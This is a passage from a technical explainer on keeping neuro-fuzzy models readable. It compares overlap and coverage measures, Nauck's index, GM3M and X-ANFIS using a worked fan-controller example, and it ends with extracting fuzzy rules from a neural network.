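Before training, the fan's curves cross at 20 °C, one width from each centre, so the highest shared point is e^(−1/2), or 0.61. About 16% of each curve's area lies beyond the crossing. The shared area is therefore 0.32 times the area of one curve and the combined area is 1.68 times it, which gives a ratio of 0.19. On the rescaled axis the centres are at 0.25 and 0.75 and the widths are equal, so the distance is 0.5. After the curves merge, the three values are 0.997, 0.89 and 0.05. (The areas include the tails outside 0 to 40 °C. Counting only that range would give 0.23 and 0.92.)

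All three measures detect the merger. The table adds four other outcomes, with coverage for comparison.

| Centre and width of "cool"; of "warm" (°C) | Highest shared point | Shared over combined area | Distance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training: 10, 10; 30, 10 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Merged: 19, 14; 21, 14 | 0.997 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Both very wide: 10, 40; 30, 40 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
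| One inside the other: 20, 24; 20, 4 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Wide "cool", narrow "warm": 10, 16; 30, 4 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Far apart: 5, 3; 35, 3 | 0.000004 | 0.0000003 | 0.75 | 0.000004 |

The distance compares the two widths with each other but not with the gap between the centres. Widening both curves to 40 °C makes them nearly indistinguishable but leaves the distance at 0.50. The HTSK averaging from the previous section would have this effect on these curves in a system with 16 inputs.

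The area ratio fails when one curve lies inside the other. A room at 20 °C is then both fully cool and fully warm, yet the ratio is slightly better than before training, because a small curve shares little area with a large one. The highest shared point detects this case, but for Gaussians it depends only on the gap between the centres and the sum of the widths, so it doesn't change when "cool" grows wider and "warm" narrower by the same amount. In that row, a room at 38 °C is cool to degree 0.22 and warm to degree 0.14, which shows up in the order and coverage checks but in none of the overlap measures.

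The widely separated curves have the best overlap scores in the table but leave most rooms without a suitable word, so a distinguishability score means little without a coverage score. None of the three measures would change if both curves moved up by 5 °C or if someone swapped their labels.

*Distinguishability quantification of fuzzy sets* (Mencar, Castellano and Fanelli, 2007) compares the first two measures. Similarity measures, which include the area ratio, have better theoretical properties but usually take a lot of computation, while the highest shared point is quick to find. The paper shows that, under mild conditions that readable fuzzy models usually meet, the highest shared point is a valid substitute and procedures that reduce it also reduce similarity. This is easy to see for Gaussians of equal width, because both measures then depend only on the ratio of the gap between their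 centres to the width.

Interpreting a score also requires a standard for how much separation is enough. Khaled and colleagues report that researchers have used thresholds above about 0.4 for the distance between neighbouring sets, and their own target is 0.4 to 0.5. When they trained plain ANFIS models with five rules on nine datasets, the average distance was only 0.08 to 0.16.

These models had clearly lost much of their separation, but the target is also hard to meet. Five sets on a range from 0 to 1 have four gaps, so their centres can be at most 0.25 apart on average. Sets of equal width would therefore miss a target of 0.4 even if they were perfectly spaced. X-ANFIS, the training method proposed in the paper, reached an average of 0.50 on all nine datasets. If its centres stayed within the range, as reported, much of that distance must have come from differences in width, which don't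 necessarily make two words easier to tell apart.

An average distance can also hide unevenly spread sets. Khaled and colleagues compared two models with ten rules and the same average distance of about 0.50. One had evenly spread sets, while in the other some neighbouring centres had collapsed onto each other and parts of the range had hardly any coverage. Reporting the distance for the worst pair of sets as well as the average would have revealed the difference.

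### Nauck's index

Some researchers combine several checks into one number. Nauck (2003), in *Measuring interpretability in rule-based classification systems*, observed that people promote fuzzy systems for their readability but usually measure only their accuracy. He proposed an index for classifiers that also works for any other rule system that divides its variables into sets. Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues, in *Interpretability Indices for Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems*, give its formula as a product of three terms:

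index = complexity × coverage × partition

- Complexity is the number of classes divided by the total number of conditions in the rules.
- Coverage adds up a value's memberships in all p sets of an input. A total h of up to 1 scores h, and a larger total scores (p − h)/(p − 1). The scores are then averaged over the range and over the inputs.
- Partition is 1/(p − 1), averaged over the inputs.

The index runs from 0 to 1, and higher is more readable. For example, a classifier might decide about a window with three rules:

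- if the room is warm and humid, open it;
- if the room is warm and dry, keep it shut;
- if the room is cool, keep it shut.

There are two classes and five conditions, so complexity is 2/5 = 0.4. Each input has two sets, so partition is 1. Temperature uses the fan's starting curves, and humidity uses "dry" and "humid" in the same proportions (centres of 25% and 75%, width 25). Coverage is 0.83 for both inputs, because the curves add up to more than 1 in the middle and less than 1 at the ends. The index is 0.4 × 0.83 × 1 = 0.33.

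If training merges "cool" and "warm" as in the fan example, the coverage of temperature falls to 0.47, the average falls to 0.65, and the index drops to 0.26. If a designer instead keeps the sensible curves but splits the last rule in two, one for cool and dry rooms and one for cool and humid rooms, complexity falls to 2/8 and the index is 0.21. So the index ranks a classifier whose "cool" and "warm" mean the same thing above a sensible one with one extra rule. The three terms should be reported separately, since each is easy to interpret and their product isn't.

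The index also ignores rule weights. Pota and Esposito built a four-rule breast cancer classifier with two inputs, two conditions per rule, and sets whose memberships add up to 1. It scores 2/8 = 0.25 by Nauck's formula whether or not its rules have weights. It classified 96.1% of the cases correctly with weights and 92.7% without them. Pota and Esposito write that the weights surely make the rules less readable, but that nobody has yet devised an index to measure the loss. A designer who selects models by accuracy and Nauck's index would always choose weights that improve accuracy, because they leave the index unchanged.

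A rule can be vague about its conclusion. In one four-rule classifier, three rules each name a single class, but the other gives "benign" a probability of 0.44 and "malignant" 0.56. Multiplying the highest probability in each rule measures this vagueness. The result here is 1 × 1 × 0.56 × 1 = 0.56, compared with 1 for a classifier whose rules each name a single class.

### Comparing the trained sets with the originals

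Overlap and coverage depend on where the sets lie relative to each other and to the range. They can't reveal that "warm" has drifted to 31 °C if "cool" and "hot" have moved with it. Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera (2010), in *Integration of an Index to Preserve the Semantic Interpretability*, addressed this with GM3M, which compares each trained set with the set it started from. They designed it for triangular sets and combined three scores:

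- position: 1 minus the distance that the peak has moved, as a fraction of the largest move allowed;
- shape: how well the ratio between the left and right sides of the triangle has survived;
- area: the smaller of the old and new areas divided by the larger.

GM3M is the geometric mean of the three scores, the cube root of their product. Each score comes from the worst set in the system, so one ruined set lowers GM3M even if all the others are good.

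Suppose "warm" starts as a triangle from 16 to 32 °C with its peak at 24 °C. The method allows the peak to move up to 4 °C either way, which is half the distance to each foot. After training, the triangle runs from 17 to 32 °C with its peak at 26 °C. The position score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The sides were equal and are now 9 and 6 °C, so the shape score is 6/9 = 0.67. The area score is 7.5/8 = 0.94. If no other set has changed more, GM3M is the cube root of 0.5 × 0.67 × 0.94, or 0.68. If all the triangles had instead moved up by 2 °C without changing shape, their overlaps would be unchanged, but GM3M would fall to 0.79.

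The cube root makes low scores look better than they are. Gacto and colleagues say that small changes adapt the index to Gaussian curves, for which the shape score is always 1. If each centre may move halfway to its neighbour, the merged fan controller has a position score of 0.1, since each centre moved 9 of the permitted 10 °C, and an area score of 10/14 = 0.71. GM3M is then 0.41, a middling score for a system whose two words now mean the same thing.

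The index is also useful only if the original sets were good. Gacto and colleagues say that an expert should supply them if possible, but their own experiments started from evenly spaced triangles. A high score in those experiments shows that the sets stayed close to evenly spaced, which may not match how people use the words.

Those experiments covered nine regression datasets with 30 runs on each. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters a population of candidate systems, searched for ones with low error, few rules and high GM3M. The most accurate systems it found had higher GM3M and lower error on unseen data than systems tuned for accuracy alone. Gacto and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the extra goals and partly to a better search algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show how much the index contributed. On one dataset, a system with GM3M close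 to 1 had about 37% less test error than the untuned rules, which suggests that very small adjustments to the sets can be worth making.

GM3M in this form works only when the rules share their fuzzy sets. Galende, Gacto and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison and Design of Interpretable Linguistic vs. Scatter FRBSs*, generalised it to any type of membership function and to systems in which each rule has its own fuzzy sets. They also added an index for the meaning of the rules.

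### Comparing the indexes with one another

Since no index is standard, a few studies have tested whether different ones agree. *An empirical study on interpretability indexes through multi-objective evolutionary algorithms* (2011) compared the average number of fired rules with the logical view index, which estimates how well a set of rules satisfies certain logical properties. In separate experiments, an evolutionary algorithm traded off each index against classification error. Minimising the number of fired rules also minimised the logical view index, but the reverse did not hold. Optimising only the logical view index could therefore produce a model in which many rules contribute to each answer. This result may not carry over to other indexes.

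Razak and colleagues compared Nauck's index with the "fuzzy index", which is the output of a small fuzzy system. The system's six inputs are all counts, such as the number of rules with one, two, or three or more conditions, so merging "cool" and "warm" would not change the index. They applied both indexes to controllers for balancing a seesaw. One controller had four inputs with three fuzzy sets each and all 81 possible rules. The others split the task into three smaller controllers with nine rules each and passed the results from layer to layer.

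| Controller | Nauck's index | Fuzzy index |
|---|---|---|
| Single controller, 81 rules | 0.011 | 0.241 |
| Three controllers in two layers | 0.120 | 0.530 |
| Three controllers in three layers | 0.102 | 0.512 |

The two indexes rank the controllers in the same order, but the two-layer design scores eleven times as high as the single controller on Nauck's index and about twice as high on the fuzzy index. Such scores may be usable for ranking, but the size of the difference between two scores means little.

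Some of the gain also comes from how Razak and colleagues extended the indexes to layers. They took a weighted average of the small controllers' scores, so reading three controllers counts as about the same work as reading one. If all 27 rules were scored as a single list with 54 conditions, Nauck's index would be about 0.065 for both layered designs, still six times the single controller's score. The original difference between two and three layers comes entirely from the weights, because the small controllers have identical scores in both designs. Neither index accounts for the intermediate quantities that the first layers pass on, which may have no everyday name.

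Agreement between indexes would be better evidence if one of them had already been shown to match what readers experience. The measures above all describe the model's structure. Researchers can compute them without asking anyone to read a rule, and none shows that a reader understands the model. Tests with people are a separate line of research. Razak and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear whether several layers are easier to understand than a longer list of rules in one layer, and that experiments with real users would have to settle the question.

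## Keeping the rules readable: constraints during training and simplification afterwards

A builder can use most of these measures to keep a model readable as well as to grade it. During training, they can penalize the algorithm whenever the sets for "cool" and "warm" move closer together. After training, they help the builder decide which sets to merge and which rules to delete. Both the penalties and the later simplification can reduce accuracy, because they take away something the algorithm was using to lower the error.

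### Penalties for overlap and gaps

In *Semantic constraints for membership function optimization* (1999), de Oliveira observed that fuzzy systems tuned by neural-network learning rules or evolutionary methods generally lose their linguistic interpretation. In *Towards neuro-linguistic modeling* (1999), he proposed properties that membership functions should have and introduced constraints to ensure them during optimisation. The aim was for curves that satisfy the constraints to be suitable for linguistic labels, so that nobody would have to inspect the trained curves and judge what they mean.

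The usual way to put this into gradient training is to add terms to the error. Khaled and colleagues write the combined objective as

J̄ = J + K₁J₁ + K₂J₂

where J is the ordinary error, J₁ penalises poor coverage, J₂ penalises poor distinguishability, and the weights K₁ and K₂ set how much each counts. All three must change smoothly with the centres and widths, so that backpropagation can follow them.

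The fan controller example shows what the weights do. It uses the same straight-line readings as before (40% at 10 °C, rising to 60% at 30 °C). Both curves stay 10 °C wide, and only the gap between their centres changes. The overlap term is the highest point the two curves share, multiplied by a weight K. The example omits the coverage term to keep the arithmetic short.

| Gap between centres | Constants of the cool and warm rules | Squared error | Highest shared point | Total, K = 1 | Total, K = 10 |
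|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 °C | 38.8%, 61.2% | 2.94 | 0.49 | 3.43 | 7.81 |
| 20 °C (start) | 37.5%, 62.5% | 1.67 | 0.61 | 2.27 | 7.73 |
| 12 °C | 31.7%, 68.3% | 0.28 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 8.63 |
| 6 °C | 15.8%, 84.2% | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 9.58 |
| 2 °C | −50.3%, 150.3% | 0.0002 | 0.995 | 1.00 | 9.95 |

Without a penalty, the error keeps falling as the curves merge. With a penalty weight of K = 10, the best gap is about 21 °C, so the curves stay almost where the designer put them. With K = 1, the best gap is about 6 °C, and a room at 20 °C is then both cool and warm to degree 0.96. Only the larger weight keeps the two words distinct. The problem gives no basis for choosing the weight, and a suitable value changes if someone records the fan speed as a fraction instead of a percentage, because that divides the squared error by 10,000.

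The coverage term matters when the readings jump near 20 °C, because the error and the overlap penalty then both push the curves apart. Without the coverage term, the overlap penalty would reward the gap in the middle of the range where neither word applies.

Minimising a weighted sum can also miss some good compromises, whatever the weight. A model is a good compromise if no other model beats it on one goal without losing on the other, and all such models together form the Pareto front. Suppose only three models are possible, one with error 0 and overlap 10, one with error 6 and overlap 6, and one with error 10 and overlap 0. All three are good compromises, but no weight K on overlap selects the middle one. Its total is 6 + 6K, which is lower than the first model's 10K only if K is above 1.5, and lower than the last model's 10 only if K is below 0.67. Khaled and colleagues argue that neuro-fuzzy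 systems have inward-curving fronts like this one, because the error is a complicated function of the centres and widths with many local minima. That makes such a front possible but doesn't prove that one occurs on any particular dataset.

Penalties on overlap and coverage, like the measures behind them, also leave drift alone.

### Limits on how far the sets can move

A hard limit on each parameter restricts drift directly and needs no weight to balance against the error. Roubos and Setnes (2001), in *Compact and Transparent Fuzzy Models and Classifiers Through Iterative Complexity Reduction*, tune a Takagi-Sugeno system with two such limits. The first lets the corners of each triangular fuzzy set move only a fixed share of the input's range from where they started. The second limits the coefficients in the rules' conclusions, to keep each rule describing its own region. They say that without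 the first limit, tuning typically produces sets that stretch across the whole range and overlap one another several times over.

Suppose the limit for the fan is 10% of a 40 °C range, so each centre may move by 4 °C. "Cool" can rise to 14 °C and "warm" can fall to 26 °C, which leaves a gap of 12 °C. According to the table, the squared error drops from 1.67 to 0.28, about five sixths of the reduction that unlimited merging could achieve. The constants are 31.7% and 68.3%, which an operator would still recognise. If the widths may also grow by 4 °C, the error falls to about 0.02, but the highest shared point rises to 0.91 and the constants spread to 16.5% and 83.5%. A limit that seems tight for each parameter can therefore allow a lot of damage when all the parameters move that far at once.

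NEFCLASS instead fixes the order and overlap of neighbouring sets, so the whole group can still slide along the scale. Limiting how far each set can move from its starting position prevents this but, like GM3M, depends on that position being well chosen.

Constraints on training can be combined with merging membership functions. Paiva and Dourado (2004), in *Interpretability and learning in neuro-fuzzy systems*, found Mamdani rules by subtractive clustering. This method scores each data point by how many others lie near it, makes the highest-scoring point a cluster centre, lowers the scores of the points near it and repeats. Paiva and Dourado then constrained the tuning of the membership functions and merged those that had become similar.

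### Merging sets and deleting rules

Merging was the first of these repairs to get a standard procedure. *Similarity measures in fuzzy rule base simplification* (1998), by Setnes and co-authors, explains that fuzzy sets learned from data often overlap so much that they represent the same concept, so one common set can replace them. If that leaves two rules identical, one can be removed. Roubos and Setnes measure similarity by the Jaccard index (the area two sets share divided by the total area they cover) and merge any pair that scores above a threshold. They found thresholds between 0.4 and 0.7 generally suitable, though the best choice depends on the problem.

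For Gaussian curves 10 °C wide, a similarity threshold of 0.4 merges any two sets whose centres are less than about 11 °C apart, while a threshold of 0.7 merges only those within about 4.5 °C. If training leaves "warm" centred at 24 °C in one rule and 33 °C in another, the similarity of the two sets is 0.48. If the builder chooses a threshold of 0.4, they merge into a single "warm" centred near 28.5 °C. At 0.7 they stay separate, and "warm" means something different in each rule.

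The overlapped fan controller is a harder case. Its "cool" (19 °C) and "warm" (21 °C), both 14 °C wide, have constants of −146% and 246%, and the procedure runs as follows:

1. The similarity of the two sets is 0.89, above any threshold in the suggested range.
2. A common set centred on 20 °C replaces both.
3. Temperature now has only one set, which can't distinguish one room from another, so the procedure drops temperature from the conditions.
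4. The two rules now have the same (empty) condition, so they become one rule.
5. Refitting the remaining constant by least squares gives 50%.

The fan now runs at half speed in every room. The squared error has risen from almost nothing to 250 because the controller now ignores temperature. The two sets were nearly identical, but the model needed both, because its enormous constants turned the small difference between them into a usable signal. Merging the sets removed that difference. A high similarity score shows that two sets deserve the same word, but not that the model can do without one of them. Comparing the error before and after merging tests that.

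A later refinement rescues this example. Fuchs, Wilbik and colleagues, in *An enhanced approach to rule base simplification*, treat the situation in which all the sets of one input are highly similar. Instead of discarding the input, they remove it from the conditions and keep it in the formulas of the conclusions. For the fan, least squares then gives the single rule

speed = t + 30

which fits the readings exactly. The original rules needed merged curves and absurd constants only because constants can't follow a straight line, and a linear formula can. The repaired model is entirely readable, although nothing fuzzy is left in it.

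Merging sets disturbs the fit, so Roubos and Setnes alternate it with tuning by a genetic algorithm, a kind of evolutionary search. Their objective combines the error with the overlap of the most similar pair of sets on each input, averaged over the inputs. Unusually, they change the sign of the overlap term partway through. During the loop, the algorithm rewards similarity, so that sets which could do the same job become more alike and the next merge disturbs the fit only a little. Once no more sets can be merged, a final round of tuning penalises similarity to spread the remaining sets out so that they can be labelled.

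Roubos and Setnes tested this on a simulated plant with two inputs, using 200 readings for training and 200 from a different kind of signal for evaluation. Clustering gave five rules and ten fuzzy sets, with a separate set for each rule on each input. The first merge left eight sets, and a second merge, after a round of tuning, left five. All five rules remained, and they now share fuzzy sets, which is roughly what a reader needs to compare them. An earlier method for the same plant had picked rules from a full grid of 36, and they report very similar accuracy with far fewer rules and sets.

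It is less clear how merging the fuzzy sets affected accuracy. Roubos and Setnes call the five-set model comparable in accuracy to "the initial" model with ten sets. If they mean the model produced by clustering, before any tuning, the comparison favors the five-set model, because tuning alone had cut the ten-set model's squared error by 71% on the training data and 80% on the evaluation data. A fair comparison would be between the tuned five-set model and the tuned ten-set model.

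As another safeguard for classifiers, they add the squared distance between the output and the class number to the count of misclassified cases in the objective. If the objective counted only mistakes, a rule could conclude anything as long as the rules' combined output fell on the right side of the boundary. The distance term draws each rule's conclusion towards an actual class, which helps prevent a black box that works only by interpolating between rules.

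**Deleting.** Merging sets shortens the vocabulary but often leaves the number of rules unchanged, as it did here. Casillas and colleagues distinguish three kinds of rules worth deleting: redundant rules, which duplicate what other rules do; erroneous rules, which distort the output; and conflicting rules, which do harm only in combination with certain others. Removing any of these can improve both readability and accuracy on new data. They also describe combining neighbouring rules by letting a condition list several words. For example, "if the room is warm and humid, run fast" and "if the room is hot and humid, run fast" become "if the room is warm or hot, and humid, run fast". This shortens the rule list without moving any membership curve.

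A builder can also delete an input, either from the whole model or from single rules. Casillas and colleagues point out that this can leave rules with the same condition and opposite conclusions, as happens to "warm and humid, run fast" and "warm and dry, run slowly" when humidity is removed. The usual answer is to merge the two rules, but a merged rule that runs the fan at medium speed in warm rooms would be wrong for both humid and dry ones. Deleting a rule is also risky in systems that normalise the firing strengths, because the rule that fits next best takes over the empty region at nearly full weight, however badly it fits. This is how a rule for cool, dry rooms came to control a hot, dry one.

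### Searching for a range of trade-offs

Penalties, limits and thresholds all require choosing a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity before seeing its effects. An evolutionary search can postpone that choice. It evolves a population of models, keeps those that no other model beats on every goal, and ends with a range from accurate and complicated to simple and rough. Because it doesn't need slopes, its goals can include counts, such as the number of rules, which gradient descent can't optimise. Khaled and colleagues describe one such method, by Pulkkinen and Koivisto, that tunes bell-shaped curves while limiting how high neighbouring sets may cross and requiring strong coverage everywhere. They give the amount of computation as the main objection.

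Not all genetic methods optimize for readability. Alcalá, Alcalá-Fdez and colleagues (2005), in *Hybrid learning models to get the interpretability–accuracy trade-off in fuzzy modeling*, start from rules found by Wang and Mendel's method. They encode each candidate model as two strings, one with a 1 or 0 to keep or drop each rule and the other with a weight between 0 and 1 for each rule. The score is the squared error alone. Dropping a rule worsens the score unless the remaining rules are at least as accurate without it, so any simplification is a by-product of accuracy. They consider the weights compatible with good interpretability because the fuzzy sets don't change, which is the position Nauck disputed.

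Fazendeiro and Valente de Oliveira, in *Semantic issues in the tuning of fuzzy systems with genetic algorithms*, used the 1999 constraints in a search of this kind. Their stated aim was to keep the membership functions meaningful without sacrificing performance. They applied the method to controlling a drug that relaxes a patient's muscles, where a doctor has good reason to want to check the rules.

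### X-ANFIS

Khaled and colleagues wanted the compromises that an evolutionary search can reach at the lower cost of gradient descent. They also object to repairing a model after training, because the repair can search only the neighbourhood of the model it starts from. X-ANFIS therefore keeps the two goals apart, and gives each its own step in every training round:

1. With the sets fixed, least squares finds the constants in the rules' conclusions. A small extra term in the formula discourages very large constants.
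2. Gradient descent moves the centres and widths of the sets to reduce the prediction error.
3. Gradient descent moves only the centres, to bring each pair of neighbouring sets on each input closer to a target separation.

Training stops when the error on separate validation data no longer improves. The extra term in the least squares is very weak. With the paper's setting, it would change the overlapped fan's constants only from −146% and 246% to about −140% and 240%, so the separation step has to protect against such values.

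Separation is the distance measure D from the previous section, which combines the differences in centres and widths for one pair. The separation step reduces ½(D − 0.5)², where 0.5 is the upper end of the target range. For the overlapped fan, D is 0.05. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves "cool" from 19 to 17.2 °C and "warm" from 21 to 22.8 °C. The next accuracy step pulls them back towards each other, and the two steps continue to alternate. Khaled and colleagues hold the widths fixed during the separation step because the algorithm could otherwise reach the target by shrinking them, which would leave gaps in coverage.

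Alternating small gradient steps between the two goals would be nearly the same as gradient descent on a weighted sum of them, with the two learning rates as the weights, if both steps moved the same parameters. X-ANFIS differs because it adjusts the widths only to reduce the prediction error, but adjusts the centres for both goals.

X-ANFIS also replaces the Gaussian with the Cauchy curve, 1 / (1 + ((x − c)/γ)²), which is the generalized bell with its steepness b set to 1 and has heavier tails. Five widths from the centre, a Gaussian has fallen to 0.000004 and a Cauchy curve only to 0.04. Khaled and colleagues trained 30-rule systems on data from a power station, starting from six different widths. R², the share of the variation in the output that a model explains, was about 0.94 for the Cauchy systems from every starting width. The Gaussian systems did as well when they started wide, but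 their R² fell to about −3.9 at starting widths of 0.0625 and below, which is worse than always guessing the average.

This matters for readability because narrow sets are easier to tell apart, and builders who start with wide Gaussians for stability give up that separation before training begins. The Gaussian's tails explain the collapse better than the factor of 1/σ³ in its gradient, which Khaled and colleagues blame. The steepest slope with respect to the width is 0.74/σ for a Gaussian and 0.5/γ for a Cauchy curve, so both grow only in inverse proportion to the width as the sets narrow. The errors reported for the collapsed systems almost exactly match those of a model that always gives the same answer, about 0.45 away from the true average on a scale from 0 to 1, so probably hardly any rule was still firing.

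The main comparison used nine public regression datasets, each with 308 to 35,040 cases and 4 to 81 inputs. Every model had five rules with constant conclusions.

| Data | R², plain ANFIS | R², X-ANFIS | Separation, plain ANFIS | Separation, X-ANFIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Concrete strength | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
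| Yacht resistance | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Bike rentals by day | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Bike rentals by hour | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Power station | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Superconductors | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Steel industry energy | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

On seven of the nine datasets, X-ANFIS has an R² between 0 and 0.02 lower than plain ANFIS. Its R² is 0.03 higher on the daily bike rentals and 0.13 lower on airfoil noise, where the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (0.53 to 0.58 for plain ANFIS, 0.33 to 0.51 for X-ANFIS). When the fit is good, a small drop in R² can mean a large relative increase in error. On the power station data, the unexplained share of the variance rises from 0.06 to 0.08, which is a third more squared error.

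Plain ANFIS also used Gaussian curves while X-ANFIS used Cauchy curves, so the comparison changes two things at once. The test with 30 rules suggests that the type of curve makes little difference on the power station data, but there is no equivalent test for the other eight datasets.

Khaled and colleagues also trained 500 models per dataset with the penalty added to the error, using weights from 0.01 to 10. These did much worse, and the best of them on the power station data reached an R² of 0.84. This may be because the weights were too large, so the experiment doesn't settle whether alternating steps are needed, although the paper presents it as evidence that weighted sums can't find the compromises that X-ANFIS finds. The penalty adds up the squared shortfall in separation over all neighbouring pairs. Five rules and four inputs make 16 such pairs, and at plain ANFIS's separation of 0.11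 the sum is about 2.4. Even the smallest weight turns that into 0.024, about eight times plain ANFIS's squared error of roughly 0.003, so the search never covered the range where accuracy counts for most. Weights a hundred times smaller might have given much better compromises.

Five sets whose centres stay within the range can have an average separation score of 0.50 only if their widths differ. Khaled and colleagues say that they bound both the centres and the widths to that range. If the centres are evenly spaced and every pair meets the target, the widths of neighbouring sets must differ by about 0.43.

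On a temperature scale from 0 to 40 °C, that means sets called "cold", "cool", "mild", "warm" and "hot", centred at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 °C, with widths of, say, 3, 20, 3, 20 and 3 °C. Every neighbouring pair scores 0.49, nearly the full target, so the separation step would barely change these sets. But a room at 30 °C is "cool" to degree 0.5, a room at 20 °C is both "cool" and "warm" to degree 0.8, and "mild" fits best only between 18.7 and 21.3 °C. The score leaves out the overlap between "cool" and "warm" because they aren't neighbours. These sets are invented, and trained ones may look different, but any five sets that satisfy both the bounds and the target must get much of their separation from unequal widths.

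If the centres had been free to leave the range, sets of equal width could have met the target with centres at −20, 0, 20, 40 and 60 °C, and two of the five would have described room temperatures that never occur.

The problem lies more in the target than in the algorithm. For p sets of equal width inside the range, the average separation can't exceed 1/(p − 1), which is 0.5 for three sets, 0.25 for five and 0.11 for ten. Khaled and colleagues found that separating the sets of 50 rules forces a choice between coverage and meaning, and concluded that the difficulty grows with the number of rules, not the number of inputs, but by this arithmetic it begins with the fourth set. Their evenly spread ten-rule model also averaged about 0.50. Evenly spaced centres in the permitted range would contribute only 0.11 to that, and the widths would have to alternate sharply to make up the rest. A target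 that shrinks as the number of sets grows, or one that divides the gap between two centres by their widths, would avoid this.

So achieving a high separation score causes the modest losses in the table, but the score doesn't guarantee five usable words. The paper prints no rules that would let a reader check whether the words are usable.

### What readability costs in accuracy

Casillas and colleagues treat interpretability and accuracy as contradictory aims. They cite Zadeh's principle of incompatibility, which holds that once a system is complex enough, statements about it can almost never be both precise and meaningful. The experimental results are more mixed, and the fan controller helps explain why.

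Its starting curves, 20 °C apart, leave a squared error of 1.67 against a total variation of 250 in the readings, so the readable version already explains 99.3% of the variation. Training merges the curves only to fit the remaining 0.7%. When unconstrained training makes the words meaningless for so small a gain, a constraint that prevents this sacrifices almost no accuracy. Most of the X-ANFIS losses are about this small, although it is doubtful how much separation the curves gained in return.

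The accuracy lost to constraints also depends on what else in the model can adapt. With constant conclusions, the fan model can follow a straight line only if its curves merge. With linear formulas it can follow the line without merging them, so accuracy and readability no longer conflict. Formulas are harder to read than constants, so using them moves the difficulty from the conditions to the conclusions, but a formula such as t + 30 is a much smaller problem for the reader than two words that mean the same thing.

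Limits on the sets may even improve accuracy on new data, because they can prevent some overfitting. On one of the datasets that Gacto and colleagues used, rules with very small adjustments to their sets performed much better than the untuned rules. On the breast cancer data, the four-rule NEFCLASS classifier performed as well as the one with 18 rules. Both cases involve small models on fairly easy problems, where a few well-placed sets capture most of the patterns in the data.

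Performance suffers badly when the data need distinctions that the permitted vocabulary can't express. NEFCLASS lost accuracy on the same cancer data when it had only two sets per variable, and forcing the merged fan sets into one made the controller useless. The loss on airfoil noise may have the same cause, since five constant rules fitted those data poorly to begin with. But the rules fitted the steel data even worse, and the loss there was only 0.01, so a poor fit alone doesn't predict the size of the loss. Khaled and colleagues offer no explanation. A builder has to measure the loss by training the same model with and without the constraint, using the same type of curve and number of rules, and comparing the two on data not used to train either.

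## Extracting fuzzy rules from an ordinary trained network

A builder can also train an ordinary network and translate it into fuzzy rules afterwards. The network contains no fuzzy rules during training, so training needs no constraints to keep the rules' words meaningful. An exact translation gives the same output as the network for every input. An approximate translation may give different outputs for some inputs, but its rules can be shorter or simpler.

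### One rule for each hidden unit

Benítez, Castro and Requena published the best-known exact translation in *Are artificial neural networks black boxes?* (1997). It turns a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer into a list of fuzzy rules, one for each hidden unit. They offered it as a reason to stop calling neural networks black boxes.

A very small network for the fan shows how. It has one hidden unit, which computes a weighted sum of temperature t and humidity h:

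s = 0.2t + 0.05h − 7

speed = 20 + 60 × σ(s)

Here σ(s) is the S-shaped function 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). At 26 °C and 55% humidity, s is 0.95, σ(s) is 0.72 and the fan runs at 63%.

Since σ(s) lies between 0 and 1, it can serve as a degree of membership. The hidden unit becomes the rule "if 0.2t + 0.05h − 7 is large, add 60 points to the speed", with σ as the membership function of "large". A network with more hidden units adds up the contributions of all its rules without dividing by the sum of the firing strengths. The number in each rule is therefore a contribution to the fan speed, not a fan speed itself, and can easily be negative, such as −30.

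This step only renames the parts of the network. The condition still mixes temperature and humidity, and a reader would want a separate condition for each. Benítez and colleagues separate them with an operator called the interactive-or, which rests on a property of σ. If a = σ(s), the ratio a / (1 − a) equals e^s. Because e^(s+u) is e^s times e^u, adding two sums multiplies their ratios. With a = σ(s) and b = σ(u), turning the product of the ratios back into a membership gives

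σ(s + u) = ab / ((1 − a)(1 − b) + ab)

The right-hand side is the interactive-or of a and b. For two memberships of 0.9 it gives 0.81 / 0.82, or 0.988. For 0.9 and 0.1 it gives 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. The same step works for any number of terms, so the fan rule splits into the three conditions "0.2t is large", "0.05h is large" and "−7 is large". At 26 °C and 55% humidity, their degrees of truth are 0.995, 0.940 and 0.0009, and the interactive-or of the three is 0.72, as before.

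### What "interactive-or" means

The table compares the operator with a common "and" (the product) and a common "or" (a + b − ab).

| Two memberships | "And" | "Or" | Interactive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

Mantas, Puche and Mantas (2006), in *Extraction of similarity based fuzzy rules from artificial neural networks*, explain the interactive-or, which they call the symmetric sum, with the example of judging a car. Criteria such as safety, comfort and acceleration are each scored from 0 (bad) to 1 (good). If the scores are combined with "and", one bad score is enough to make the overall rating bad, while with "or", one good score is enough to make it good. With the interactive-or, good and bad scores offset each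 other, scores on the same side reinforce each other, and a score of 0.5 has no effect.

People do weigh evidence this way, but everyday speech has no conjunction for it, and the "or" in the operator's name is misleading. Someone who reads the fan rule as an "or" would expect high humidity alone to make it fire strongly. At 5 °C and 90% humidity, "0.05h is large" holds to degree 0.99, but the rule fires at only 0.18. Weak evidence can also add up, so that ten conditions that each hold to degree 0.6, barely above neutral, produce a firing strength of 0.98.

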